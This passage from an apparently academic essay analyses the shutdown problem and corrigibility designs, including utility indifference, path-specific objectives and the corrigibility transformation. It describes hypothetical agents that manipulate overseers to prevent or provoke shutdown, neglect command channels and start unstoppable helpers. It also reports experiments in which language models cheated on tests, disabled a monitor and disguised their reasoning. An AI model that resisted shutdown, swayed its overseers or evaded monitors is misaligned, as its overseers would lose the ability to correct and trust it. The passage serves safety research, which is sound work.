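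The comparison includes the cost of swaying, which does not depend on the command. To isolate the effect that passes through the command, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual. Let C(d) be the command the human would give if the assistant's first decision were d. Then U[C(d)] is the utility if the human gave that command but the assistant's first decision stayed as it actually was, which leaves out every other consequence of d.

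For the assistant that sways the human, let d be the decision to leave them alone. In the nested counterfactual, the assistant still loses 0.5 for swaying the human, but the human says "stop" 18% of the time, as they would if nobody had swayed them. The assistant therefore gets 8.2 − 0.5 = 7.7 instead of 9.5. Its influence on the command adds 1.8, or 1.3 after subtracting the 0.5.

A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, in some situation that the agent can face and for some alternative decision d, every optimal policy satisfies

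E[U[X(d)] | paᴰ] ≠ E[U | paᴰ],

where paᴰ is what the agent observes. The command meets this condition here, since 7.7 is different from 9.5.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision can't change X or changing X can't affect the agent's utility. To show that the path is sufficient, they construct a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and each later node on the path copies the one before it, so the utility equals the decision. The optimal choice is 1, and resetting X to the value it would have had after a choice of 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

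### The path that a response requires

If a diagram admits a response incentive on the command at D2, its minimal reduction has a path from C to D2. A utility node must also lie downstream of D2, because otherwise no observation would be requisite. The diagram therefore contains C → D2 → U, possibly with other nodes in between. If D1 can affect the command, the path extends to

D1 → C → D2 → U.

This path runs from a decision (D1) through the command (C) to utility (U), so it passes the control test. Cutting the part from C to U would also remove the assistant's reason to respond, so a designer would have to intervene on the link from D1 to C or on the payoffs instead.

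As with response incentives, an analyst can test D1 by treating D2 as a chance node. Carey defines four versions of an incentive for agents that make several decisions. They differ in whether the incentive must be present for all policies at the other decisions or only some, and whether those policies must be optimal. The test rules out all four versions if it finds no path, but a path shows only that the weakest version is possible, meaning that some model and some policy at the other decisions, not necessarily an optimal one, give the agent the incentive.

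Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only when both show 9. The agent has an incentive to control the second dial if the first shows 9, but not if the first shows 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second shows. Likewise, in the original example, an assistant that will work whatever the human says has no reason to influence what they say. Nor does an assistant that can see whether the task is harmful, because it does best to ignore the command. The test still finds a path in that case, since a chance node in place of D2 might respond to anything it receives.

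The diagram shows that an agent that responds to commands may have an incentive to control them if it can affect them beforehand. Whether it does depends on the specific probabilities and utilities.

### Preventing "stop" and provoking it

In the example with two decisions, the assistant earns 8.2 + 0.18s if it leaves the human alone and s − 0.5 if it sways the human to say "stop".

| Payoff s for halting after "stop" | Leave the human alone | Prevent "stop" | Provoke "stop" |
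|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 9.82 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 10.36 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

The assistant does best to prevent "stop" when s is below about 7.2, and to provoke it when s is above about 10.6. Between these values it leaves the human alone, but only because of the cost. At s = 9, hearing "go" every time would be worth 10, which is 0.18 more than the assistant earns by not interfering. The control incentive is therefore still present, and an assistant that found a way to sway people for less than 0.18 would use it. (At s = 10 both commands are worth the same, which is the starting point for some proposed remedies.)

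Soares and colleagues studied this difficulty under the name of the shutdown problem. They asked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
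4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent pursue its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility comes from its normal goal if they leave the button alone and from a separate shutdown goal if they press it. The payoff for shutting down plays the same role as s. Soares and colleagues prove that if the agent has some costly way to make a press less likely, there is a threshold below which a low shutdown payoff makes that action worthwhile. The threshold is

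v − pχ/δ,

where v is the normal utility after the manipulative action, χ is what the action costs, p is the chance that the button stays unpressed if the agent doesn't interfere, and δ is how much the action raises that chance. Putting in the assistant's numbers gives 9.5 − 0.82 × 0.5/0.18, or about 7.2, as before. A second theorem covers the opposite case, in which a shutdown payoff that is too high makes it worthwhile to get the button pressed.

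An agent with this second incentive could be dangerous if it cannot reach the button. Soares and colleagues warn that it might do harm on purpose to make people press the button, since people shut down systems that misbehave. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, sees advantages in an AI system whose goal is to be shut down. Shutdown is easier to define than most plausible goals, and a system that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The argument is strongest for a system that can press its own off-button, since it has no need to provoke people into pressing it.

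### Thornley's theorems

The theorems of Soares and colleagues apply to agents that maximise expected utility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. In its setting, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. At first, these actions change only the probability of a press.

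The first theorem concerns agents that prefer what they expect to happen if the button stays unpressed. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
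- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whichever prospect it prefers.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between prospects to which it is indifferent.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.

In outline, the proof considers an agent that thinks ahead and treats each action as a gamble between a future in which the button is pressed and one in which it isn't. Trying to prevent the press makes the second future more likely, so an agent that prefers that future prefers to try to prevent the press.

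An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack one. Thornley considers an agent that might discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run, which ends early with a shutdown, or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it also has complete preferences, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is indifferent. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 in the long run to 3 in the short run. Each short-run outcome can therefore tie with at most one long-run outcome. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. Those preferences give it a reason to influence the button.

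The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to interfere with the button. Suppose the agent would give up one fact now to discover three more later, so that it prefers 4 facts followed by 8 to 5 followed by 5. If it also prefers 5 followed by 5 to 5 followed by a shutdown, it must prefer 4 followed by 8 to 5 followed by a shutdown. It would therefore give up a fact now to avoid a later shutdown, at least when it could then discover 8 facts. More patient agents will give up more. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law of shutting down AI agents, describes this as a trade-off, because being patient and able to distinguish finely between options makes an agent useful but can also strengthen its reason to manipulate the button.

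Thornley intends the theorems as a guide for designers. An agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one condition, so designers can look for a condition that a useful agent could do without. Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button is an obvious candidate, since it violates the sixth condition of the first theorem. But Thornley doubts that anyone could verify such training, because interference is a complicated concept and nobody can yet predict or explain the behaviour of AI systems well enough. (He has also been exploring agents whose preferences are incomplete.)

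The first theorem does not show that an agent will prefer to keep running. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that continuing to run might serve one of them without serving all of them together. This matters most when the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, because that would set back many of its own goals as well as everyone else's.

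Thorstad also distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when he asks. The assistant in the example has similar preferences whenever s is above 0. Before it hears a command, it prefers to work, but given that the human has said "stop", it prefers to halt. This conditional preference explains why it obeys, but doesn't determine what it will do before the command. With a low s, it obeys every "stop" but still goes to some trouble to prevent one, much as an obedient dog might learn to stay out of earshot.

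### Help and manipulation

An assistant can also influence commands for the better. Suppose it has the original objective and the human makes mistakes 10% of the time. Before the human gives a command, the assistant could ask a clarifying question that makes them look again and cuts their error rate to 2%. It could instead pressure them until they say "go" to everything.

| First action | Original objective | Command in the objective, s = 0 |
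|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 9 − 14 × 0.02 = 8.72 | 8.84 |
| Press for "go" | 4 | 10 |

(The table leaves out any cost of asking or pressing. The question lowers the frequency of "stop" from 18% to 11.6%, which is where the 8.84 comes from.)

Asking and pressing both work through the command, along the same arrows, so the control test does not distinguish between them. Under the original objective, the command has an instrumental control incentive because the question is worth asking. Removing that incentive would also remove the assistant's reason to ask. Under the second objective, the same incentive gives the assistant a reason to press.

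The original objective has one protection against this kind of pressure: the command affects the payoff only by informing the assistant's own decision, and an agent that can always ignore information gains nothing by making it less informative. The protection disappears if the objective depends on the command directly, or if the human can stop the assistant without its cooperation. It also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will deal honestly with the human, because the chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what they request has learned as much about what the user values as one that leaves them alone.

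Soares and colleagues saw the same ambiguity in their theorems. An agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent corrigible may reassure its programmers and so make them less likely to press the shutdown button. In the model, this counts as giving something up to prevent a press, although people wouldn't normally call it manipulation.

Carey and Everitt try to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence by looking at what the human ends up doing. They represent the shutdown problem by a path D1 → H → D2 → S → U, where H is the human's request, S is whether the system shuts down, and U is the human's utility. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing looks worse than shutting down. A cautious agent is one for which the expected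 utility of shutting it down is never below a neutral level of 0. An assistant that presses someone into saying "go" to tasks they know to be harmful fails the vigilance condition.

Any agent that meets all three conditions benefits the human on average. In each situation, either continuing looks at least as good as shutting down, or the human says "stop" and the agent obeys. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down is not harmful.

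This definition still allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall effect was good enough that a vigilant human would let it continue. It could even manipulate people into being vigilant. Carey and Everitt acknowledge both points. They chose a definition based on behaviour partly because people can test behaviour without seeing inside the agent or assuming that it maximises anything.

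### Intent and side effects

Soares and colleagues originally required that an agent not attempt to manipulate anyone, which concerns what the agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and Ward and colleagues (2024), whose work Carey describes, define intent causally. Suppose an agent chooses policy π* over a worse policy π′. It intends to influence X if π′ would have done at least as well had X been certain to turn out as it does under π*. If the influence depends on several variables together, the definition uses a smallest set of variables for which this is true. Carey adds a counterpart test of whether π* would do no better than π′ if it lost its influence over X.

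The assistant that prevents "stop" when s is 0 meets both definitions. Leaving the human alone would have earned 10 if "go" had been certain anyway, more than 9.5. Swaying the human without affecting the command would have earned 7.7, less than the 8.2 from leaving them alone.

Intent is more selective than an instrumental control incentive. Suppose that, under the original objective, the assistant can do some earlier work quickly or slowly. Working quickly earns an extra 3 but distracts the human, whose error rate rises from 10% to 20%. The optimal assistant works quickly, because that earns 3 + 6.2 = 9.2, while working slowly earns 7.6. The command has an instrumental control incentive, since the assistant would earn 10.6 if it could work quickly without distracting the human. But the assistant does not intend to affect the command by working quickly. If it were guaranteed the distracted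 human's commands either way, working slowly would earn only 6.2, so it would still work quickly.

However, an assistant that asks the clarifying question intends to influence the command just as much as one that presses for "go". The concept of intent distinguishes purposes from side effects, but not good purposes from bad ones. Intent also has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, so the arrows in a graph are not enough to tell the two concepts apart.

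Side effects can also be harmful. Carey therefore defines a broader "impact incentive", which is present if every optimal policy shifts a variable by more than a chosen amount from its value under some baseline policy. A diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even on separate paths. If someone cut the line between the human and the fast-working assistant, the command would no longer affect the assistant's utility, so the assistant would have no incentive to control it. But the assistant would still distract the human, which would make their commands worse.

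The result can also depend on what the analyst treats as the agent. Carey describes a learning system that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent's objective is the reward itself, the agent has a control incentive on the next state of the world. If its objective is only to pick the highest estimate, its effect on the next state is a side effect. The system's behavior, and any harm it may do, is the same under both descriptions.

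### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Carey and colleagues suggested scoring a content recommender by the clicks a user would have made with their original opinions. The influenced opinions then don't affect the objective, so the system has no control incentive over them. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman object in *Counterfactual control incentives* that the system may still manipulate opinions.

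In their example, an algorithm chooses an opponent for a new player of a mobile game to encourage the player to buy a weapon. A sword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. Losing to someone with a mace makes the player overrate maces and also begins to teach them how to use one. The designers score the algorithm by what the player would buy if they had the new skill but still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

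Ranking and skill always change together, so the data cannot show which of them leads to the purchase. If the algorithm's model attributes the purchase to skill, it will predict that the player would buy the mace even with their original ranking, and the algorithm will keep choosing opponents with maces.

The framework's developers agreed that an agent may influence a variable on which it has no control incentive. They had recently added "instrumental" to the name to make clear that the concept covers control as a means to utility, not side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger goes further, because such an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The developers accepted that there might be subtleties here, and *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* lists the problem as further work.

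The objection does not refute the theorem. If the player's ranking really leads to the purchase, the revised objective gives no reason to choose the mace. The algorithm chooses it because it has learned a different causal model that fits the same data. The analyst's diagram can therefore be correct and still fail to predict what the system does. The same could happen with commands if designers gave an assistant credit for informing its overseer but none for reassuring them. If its explanations had always done both, the assistant could attribute every "go" to the information and remain just as reassuring.

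## Designs that keep the response and remove the control incentive

Designers can remove an assistant's reason to influence commands, while keeping its reason to follow them, by changing either what each command is worth to the assistant or how they calculate its score. In any such design, the assistant's decision after the command (D2) must still depend on the command, and the assistant must not gain by using its earlier decision, made before the command (D1), to change the command.

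### Making both commands worth the same

In the example with two decisions, working after "go" earns 10, halting after "stop" earns s, and disobeying either command earns 0. If the designers set s to 10, the assistant earns 10 by leaving the human alone and 9.5 by swaying them, because swaying still reduces the reward by 0.5 but no longer brings any benefit. If the human says "stop", halting earns 10 and working earns 0, so the assistant obeys.

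The diagram is the same as before, so the graphical test still indicates a possible control incentive. The incentive is absent only because two numbers happen to be equal, which the diagram's arrows don't represent.

According to Carey and Everitt, this approach, known as utility indifference, goes back to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong. It calculates the payment for halting instead of fixing it in advance, since the value of working can vary. Let p be the probability of "go", N the agent's average payoff after "go", and S its average payoff after "stop". The agent receives an extra N − S whenever the human says "stop", so it expects

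pN + (1 − p)(S + N − S) = N.

The probability p no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by making either command more likely. At its first decision, it plans as if the human were certain to say "go".

The reward for halting has to match what the agent itself expects to earn by working. If the assistant expects to earn 12 by working and the designers give it 10 for halting, preventing "stop" is worth 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 to it, and it will sway anyone it can if doing so reduces its reward by less than that.

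Another gap appears when the command carries information about the task. N is an average over the occasions when the human says "go", so an assistant can raise it by changing which tasks get a "go". With the original stakes, working earns 10 on a harmless task and −50 on a harmful one. If the assistant leaves the human alone, N is 7.6/0.82, or about 9.27. If it can instead alarm the human, without a penalty, into saying "stop" to every harmful task and half of the harmless ones, every "go" is worth 10. The compensation makes every "stop" worth 10 as well, so the assistant raises the alarm. The human receives no compensation, so the human's average payoff drops from 7.6 to 4.5.

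### What an indifferent assistant neglects

Suppose the simpler payoffs apply, with s at 10, and the line between the human and the assistant needs upkeep, which lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.1. If the line fails, the assistant receives "go" every time. The assistant gets 9.9 if it maintains the line and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the line fail and works on every task. A human with the original stakes then gets 4 instead of 7.6.

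An assistant with the original objective would have accepted a loss of up to 3.6 on that objective to keep the line open, because it needed the information. Making the two commands equally valuable removed the assistant's reason to influence the human, but it also left the assistant with no reason to listen.

Soares and colleagues had already noticed such failures. As Carey and Everitt summarise them, an indifferent agent need not look after equipment that matters only during a shutdown, make sure its instructions are correct, or avoid building subagents that ignore shutdown commands. Suppose that at D1 the assistant can start a helper program that adds 1 to the payoff after "go" but that nobody can stop. Starting it raises both N, from 10 to 11, and the compensation, so the assistant starts it. When the human says "stop", the assistant halts but the helper keeps running.

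Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference works under four conditions. The human must give each command with some positive probability, and shutting down must never be harmful. The agent must still be able to obey after any first action. Finally, if the agent plans as if "go" were certain, its plan must leave the human vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever continuing looks worse. This last condition assumes much of what the designers were trying to achieve. Even when all four hold, the result guarantees obedience only to commands that people actually give, not to a "stop" forced from outside.

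### Planning for each command separately

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, from 2016, has the agent prepare for both commands without considering how likely they are. In Carey and Everitt's version, with a penalty of k for failing to stop, the agent maximises

E[normal payoff | do(C = go)] − k × P(not halted | do(C = stop)).

The calculation sets the command from outside, so nothing the assistant does at D1 can change it, and swaying the human does not raise the assistant's score. If k is large enough, the assistant still halts on "stop", even if the human has never said "stop". This is because the score gives that case full weight no matter how rare it is.

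This fixes the problem with the helper. Starting it now earns 11 − k, compared with 10 for not starting it, so any k above 1 deters the assistant. The assistant also has a reason to maintain the equipment it needs to shut down. It gains nothing by alarming the human, because a forced "go" covers every task, good or bad, whether or not anyone has raised an alarm.

But a forced "go" also carries no information about the task. If a harmful task scored −100 instead of −50, working on every task would average −1, so a causally indifferent assistant would halt even when the human said "go". It would score 0, whereas following the human's real commands would average 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.1.

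Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the human informed. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulating the human raises the agent's reward whatever the human then says, and sometimes stops the human from requesting a shutdown they would prefer. With either kind of indifference, the agent manipulates the human and then obeys. The human's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

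### Scoring the assistant as if it had not influenced the command

A more general method keeps the connection between commands and tasks. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world delicate when it is hard to specify a reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Commands fit this description. To reward an agent for getting the "right" commands, designers would have to know beforehand what the human ought to say.

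The method scores an action by its effects along every path except those through the delicate variable, which here is the human's command C. Let d be the assistant's first decision and d₀ a default, such as leaving the human alone. The score is the utility that would result if the assistant did d but the human gave the command they would have given under the default, C(d₀).

With the original stakes, the assistant scores 7.6 if it leaves the human alone and 7.6 − 0.5 = 7.1 if it sways them, because the calculation uses the commands the human would give if nobody had swayed them. Those commands still depend on whether the task is harmful, so the assistant has a reason to follow them. This holds even when a harmful task subtracts 100 from the score, the case in which causal indifference made the assistant useless.

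The diagram for this score has no arrow from D1 to C, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on such a score has no control incentive over the delicate variable. In the world, however, D1 can still affect C, and the agent may influence the human as a side effect of something else. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

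Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They also suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. An overseer's commands may be less stable. Someone approving the hundredth request of the day might say "go" to anything that looks like the previous ninety-nine, even if the assistant never tried to cause this. Farquhar and colleagues regard proving that a system is stable as an open problem.

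When commands are not stable, removing the control incentive can make matters worse. In an earlier example, the assistant could work quickly, but this distracted the human and raised their error rate from 10% to 20%. Suppose working quickly gains only 1. Under the original objective, the assistant works slowly, because working quickly earns 1 + 6.2 = 7.2 and working slowly earns 7.6. Under the path-specific score, working quickly earns 1 + 7.6 = 8.6, because the calculation uses the commands an undistracted human would give. The assistant therefore works quickly, and the human loses 0.4.

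Designers may also be unable to calculate the score from experiments. Suppose a progress report improves the assistant's later work and also affects what the human says. Calculating the score requires both the payoff from work based on the new report and the command the human would have given after the default report. Nobody can observe both, because the human reads only one report. Farquhar and colleagues say that experiments cannot identify the quantities in their general model, except for effects over a single time step, so designers need a causal model they trust.

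### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, gives the agent an explicit option to refuse a shutdown or a change of goal, then rewards it for not using the option. The option is there because an agent that could refuse without losing anything would have no reason to give anything up to prevent the shutdown or change in another way.

Each action has two versions, one that refuses any update sent while the action is under way and one that accepts it. (An update may be a new goal or a shutdown.) For either version, the agent receives

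Q(action, refusing) + δ if it accepts, or Q(action, refusing) if it refuses.

Q is the agent's prediction of the total future reward under its original goal if it refuses, and δ is a small constant bonus. The agent aims only for this immediate reward, which it receives before the action takes effect, so later events cannot change it.

Suppose that under its original goal, the assistant gets 10 for working and 0 if the human stops it. The bonus in the table is 1.

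| First decision | Response to "stop" | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the human alone | Accept | 8.2 | 11 |
| Sway the human | Refuse | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Sway the human | Accept | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The transformed assistant leaves the human alone and accepts whatever they say. It has no reason to provoke "stop", because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept a command, whether or not one arrives. The assistant makes its choice before it hears the command, by leaving the update mechanism free to act. That mechanism then produces the response, without a later decision by the assistant.

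The paper proves that this works for any goal that does not place value on which goal the agent has. The theorem also assumes that the environment reacts to an agent's actions and not to its goal. Until someone sends an update, the transformed agent earns as much under the original goal as an untransformed one would, and no other corrigible goal does better. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have reduced performance considerably. If the theorem's assumptions hold, it describes an exception.

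An extension covers subagents by penalising any action that creates an incorrigible one. It assumes that designers already know which actions those are.

The method has the same weakness as utility indifference when a command channel needs maintenance. If the assistant is going to refuse, it gains nothing from a working channel, so neglecting the channel scores 10 + δ and maintaining it scores 9.9 + δ. A footnote in the paper describes a milder form of the problem, in which an action that prevents updates doesn't lower the agent's score, and recommends designing the update system so that disrupting it lowers the score at least slightly. That doesn't help if the system fails without maintenance.

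The design relies on the original goal to motivate the agent to keep the human informed. But the standard version scores the agent as if it refuses whatever the human then asks, so better-informed requests don't raise its score. Designers would have to reward informing people for its own sake. The design also gives every agent a way to refuse without penalty, which could make matters worse if training failed to instil the transformed goal.

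### Tests of the transformation

Hudson tested the method in two simple grid environments and on language models. In one grid, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile represented an official shutdown channel and the other an unofficial one. The agent could disable either tile with a button, but it was supposed to disable only the unofficial one and accept a shutdown from the official one.

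Over 64 training runs, with both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted an official shutdown 89% of the time, close to the maximum that a 90% chance allows. Ordinary agents accepted it 6% of the time, and agents with a large reward for shutting down 9%. Agents that could not refuse never shut down through the official channel in this setting, and 62.5% of them pressed the button that disabled it, because being forced to respond to the command did not remove their reason to prevent it.

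In the other grid, agents collected fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update, which replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted an update in 98% of episodes, after about two steps on average. Agents that could not refuse updates received one in only 30% of episodes, because they mostly avoided supervised fruit. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation, with updates accepted in 96% of episodes. Where fruit was scarce, the rate was 74% with the reward and 95% with the transformation.

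These results support the theory in environments built to match it, but the language-model experiment is weaker evidence. Three models received programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, while a fourth monitored their reasoning. The three learned that their code would not run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat.

| | Goal: pass without getting caught | Same goal, able to disable the monitor | Transformed goal, able to disable the monitor |
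|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models kept cheating because that was the original goal, and the transformation is meant only to stop them from evading oversight. But they got the transformed goal from a prompt rather than from training, and the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The fall from 73% to 1% may therefore mostly show that they followed this instruction. The comparison also exaggerates the effect on disguised reasoning, since the other two prompts told the models to avoid getting caught. Most of the disguised reasoning came from one model, Kimi-K2.5.

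### Five utilities in order of importance

Indifference methods try to leave the agent with no interest in the command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, instead gives the agent several interests connected with human control and makes them outweigh the task. In its version of the off-switch game, the agent can also send messages to the human. Its score is a weighted sum of five utilities:

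1. Deference is +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting or shutting down without waiting.
2. Switch access is 0 if the agent leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if every message is true and −1 if any is false.
4. Caution is a penalty for changing how well other goals are satisfied.
5. Task utility is the ordinary payoff, which lies between −B and B.

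Let w₁ to w₅ be the weights, in decreasing order, and c the size of the smallest penalty for lack of caution. The main theorem requires

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + Bw₅, w₃ > w₄/2 + Bw₅, and w₄ > 2Bw₅/c.

Under these conditions, every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch working, doesn't lie and minimizes its impact, and only then considers the task. If B is 50, as in the running example, and c is 0.5, weights of 1,200, 700, 600, 400 and 1 are enough. Deference alone then changes the agent's score by 2,400 points, while the task can change it by at most 100.

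The agent's action therefore still depends on what the human says. Its incentive to change what they say is weaker but remains, because the task payoff depends on whether the human allows the action. Among true messages, the agent has a reason to choose those most likely to get the higher-scoring reply. A one-sided report can consist entirely of true statements, and an agent that says nothing also gets the full truthfulness score. The caution penalty prevents this only if it happens to count the effect on the human.

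Of the designs so far, only this one has a term specifically for protecting the command channel. An agent that neglected a line needing upkeep would save 0.1 points and lose 700. But the term penalises any increase or decrease in the chance that the switch works, so repairing a broken switch also loses 700 points. Soares and colleagues asked for the opposite, an agent that tends to repair safety measures.

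An agent might also accept small risks to the switch. An action that made the switch one percentage point less reliable would lose the agent 7 points on this term, but the agent might still take it to gain 10 points on the task. The theorem avoids this problem because its one-round game includes no such action.

Nayebi motivates the design with an impossibility result. If an agent maximises a single stream of reward, no reward function can make it corrigible in every environment where it can permanently replace its reward with a higher constant and where some catastrophes mistakenly earn a positive reward. The design still adds its five utilities into a single number, and the one-round game has no action that replaces the reward, so the main theorem doesn't show that the design overcomes this obstacle. The paper also extends its guarantee to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents,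 and bounds the probability of a violation.

In practice, developers would have to learn the five utilities from data, and another theorem bounds the effect of their mistakes. In the one-round game, the probability of a failure (not waiting, lying or having an unnecessary impact) is at most a constant times the sum of the agent's shortfall in planning and four times the largest error in its learned score. With the weights above, the constant is about 0.013, so an error of one point and perfect planning give a bound of about 5%. Keeping the error to one point is demanding when a single lie lowers the score by 1,200. The error also has to stay that small in every possible situation, including those absent from the training data.

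The paper proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, but checking a limited number of future steps is feasible.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

A further step is to remove the task from the agent's own objectives. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training language models and similar systems with a single overriding goal of keeping a designated human able to understand, guide and correct them. Everything else, including helping other people, would come from that human's instructions.

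They derive obedience from this goal. In one of their examples, the human asks the agent to draw cats. Giving orders is one way people correct an agent, and ignoring even one order would reduce their power to do so, so the agent draws the cats. It also mentions that it is using up art supplies, in case the human would like a cheaper method. A foolish agent might reason that it doesn't matter whether it draws any cats, because the pictures have no bearing on anyone's power to correct it.

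The agent is now motivated mainly by its interest in the command channel. In another example, an agent that doesn't speak English decides to learn it so that the human can correct it in words, an effort that an indifferent assistant would have no reason to make. The agent studies only when it has spare resources, and it tells the human that it will try to forget English if learning it was a mistake.

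Whether such an agent has an incentive to control what the human says depends on how designers measure the human's power to correct it. One crude measure is the average of the probability that the assistant works under do(C = go) and the probability that it halts under do(C = stop). An obedient assistant with a working line scores 1. If the line has failed and the assistant always works, it scores 0.5. The assistant therefore has a reason to maintain the line, but swaying the human changes neither probability, so the measure gives it no reason either to sway them or to refrain. Potham and Harms have a broader notion that includes the human's understanding, which an agent would reduce by misleading people. They leave the design of a formal measure to their research programme.

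An agent that obeys one person will also obey that person's bad orders. By Potham and Harms's criteria, an agent fails if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead, because it is pursuing something other than the human's power to correct it. It also fails if a human tells it to throw away the food in a pantry and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. Potham and Harms therefore call for qualified overseers, audits, legal liability and technical limits that prevent some harmful actions whatever the human orders. The technical limits would add a second constraint to an agent that was supposed to have only one goal.

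The paper also hypothesizes that corrigibility may reinforce itself, since an agent that cares about correction has a reason to become easier to correct. It proposes tests on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters but reports no results.

### What the human says and whether the assistant hears it

The upkeep example raises a doubt about the requirement. An assistant with no interest in the commands it receives has no reason to maintain the line that carries them. Maintaining the line affects which commands the assistant receives, so a ban on every incentive to influence those commands would also rule out maintenance.

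Splitting the command into two nodes helps. Let C be what the human says and M the message that reaches the assistant:

D1 → C → M → D2 → U, with a further arrow D1 → M.

Swaying the human has its effect by changing C, whereas neglecting the line affects M without changing C, so a designer can remove the agent's reason to influence C and keep its reason to look after M. The table compares the scores of three first decisions under different objectives, assuming that swaying lowers the score by 0.5 and upkeep lowers it by 0.1.

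| Objective | Maintain the line | Maintain it and sway the human to "go" | Neglect the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stakes | 7.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Utility indifference, s = 10 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 10 |
| Causal indifference, intervening on M | 9.9 | 9.4 | 10 |
| Causal indifference, intervening on C, k = 20 | 9.9 | 9.4 | −10 |
| Path-specific score on the original stakes, excluding effects through C | 7.5 | 7.0 | 4 |

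(The rows for causal indifference use the simpler payoffs, in which working after "go" is always worth 10.)

Causal indifference appears twice because the result depends on where the designer intervenes. If the calculation sets the message that the assistant receives, a broken line makes no difference. If it sets what the human says, an assistant with a broken line carries on after "stop" and loses 20, so it has a reason to maintain the line but still gains nothing by influencing the human.

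In that version, the assistant also has only a limited incentive to maintain the line. If upkeep would lower its score by more than the 10 points the task is worth, it would let the line fail and never work, since that scores 0. An agent whose only goal is to preserve human control has no such limit unless its designers build one into how they measure control. It might guard a shutdown button against people who wanted to replace the button, if it misjudged what they were doing.

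Thorstad divides the problem differently, requiring an agent to shut down when asked, not to try to prevent such requests, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. These requirements apply only in specified circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may vary. He sets aside honesty, repairing safety measures and preserving human control as separate matters. An assistant that lets its line decay to save 0.1 isn't trying to prevent requests, so it could meet his conditions without ever receiving one. His definition suits his question of whether shutdown resistance makes catastrophe likely, but a designer would also need the requirements he sets aside.

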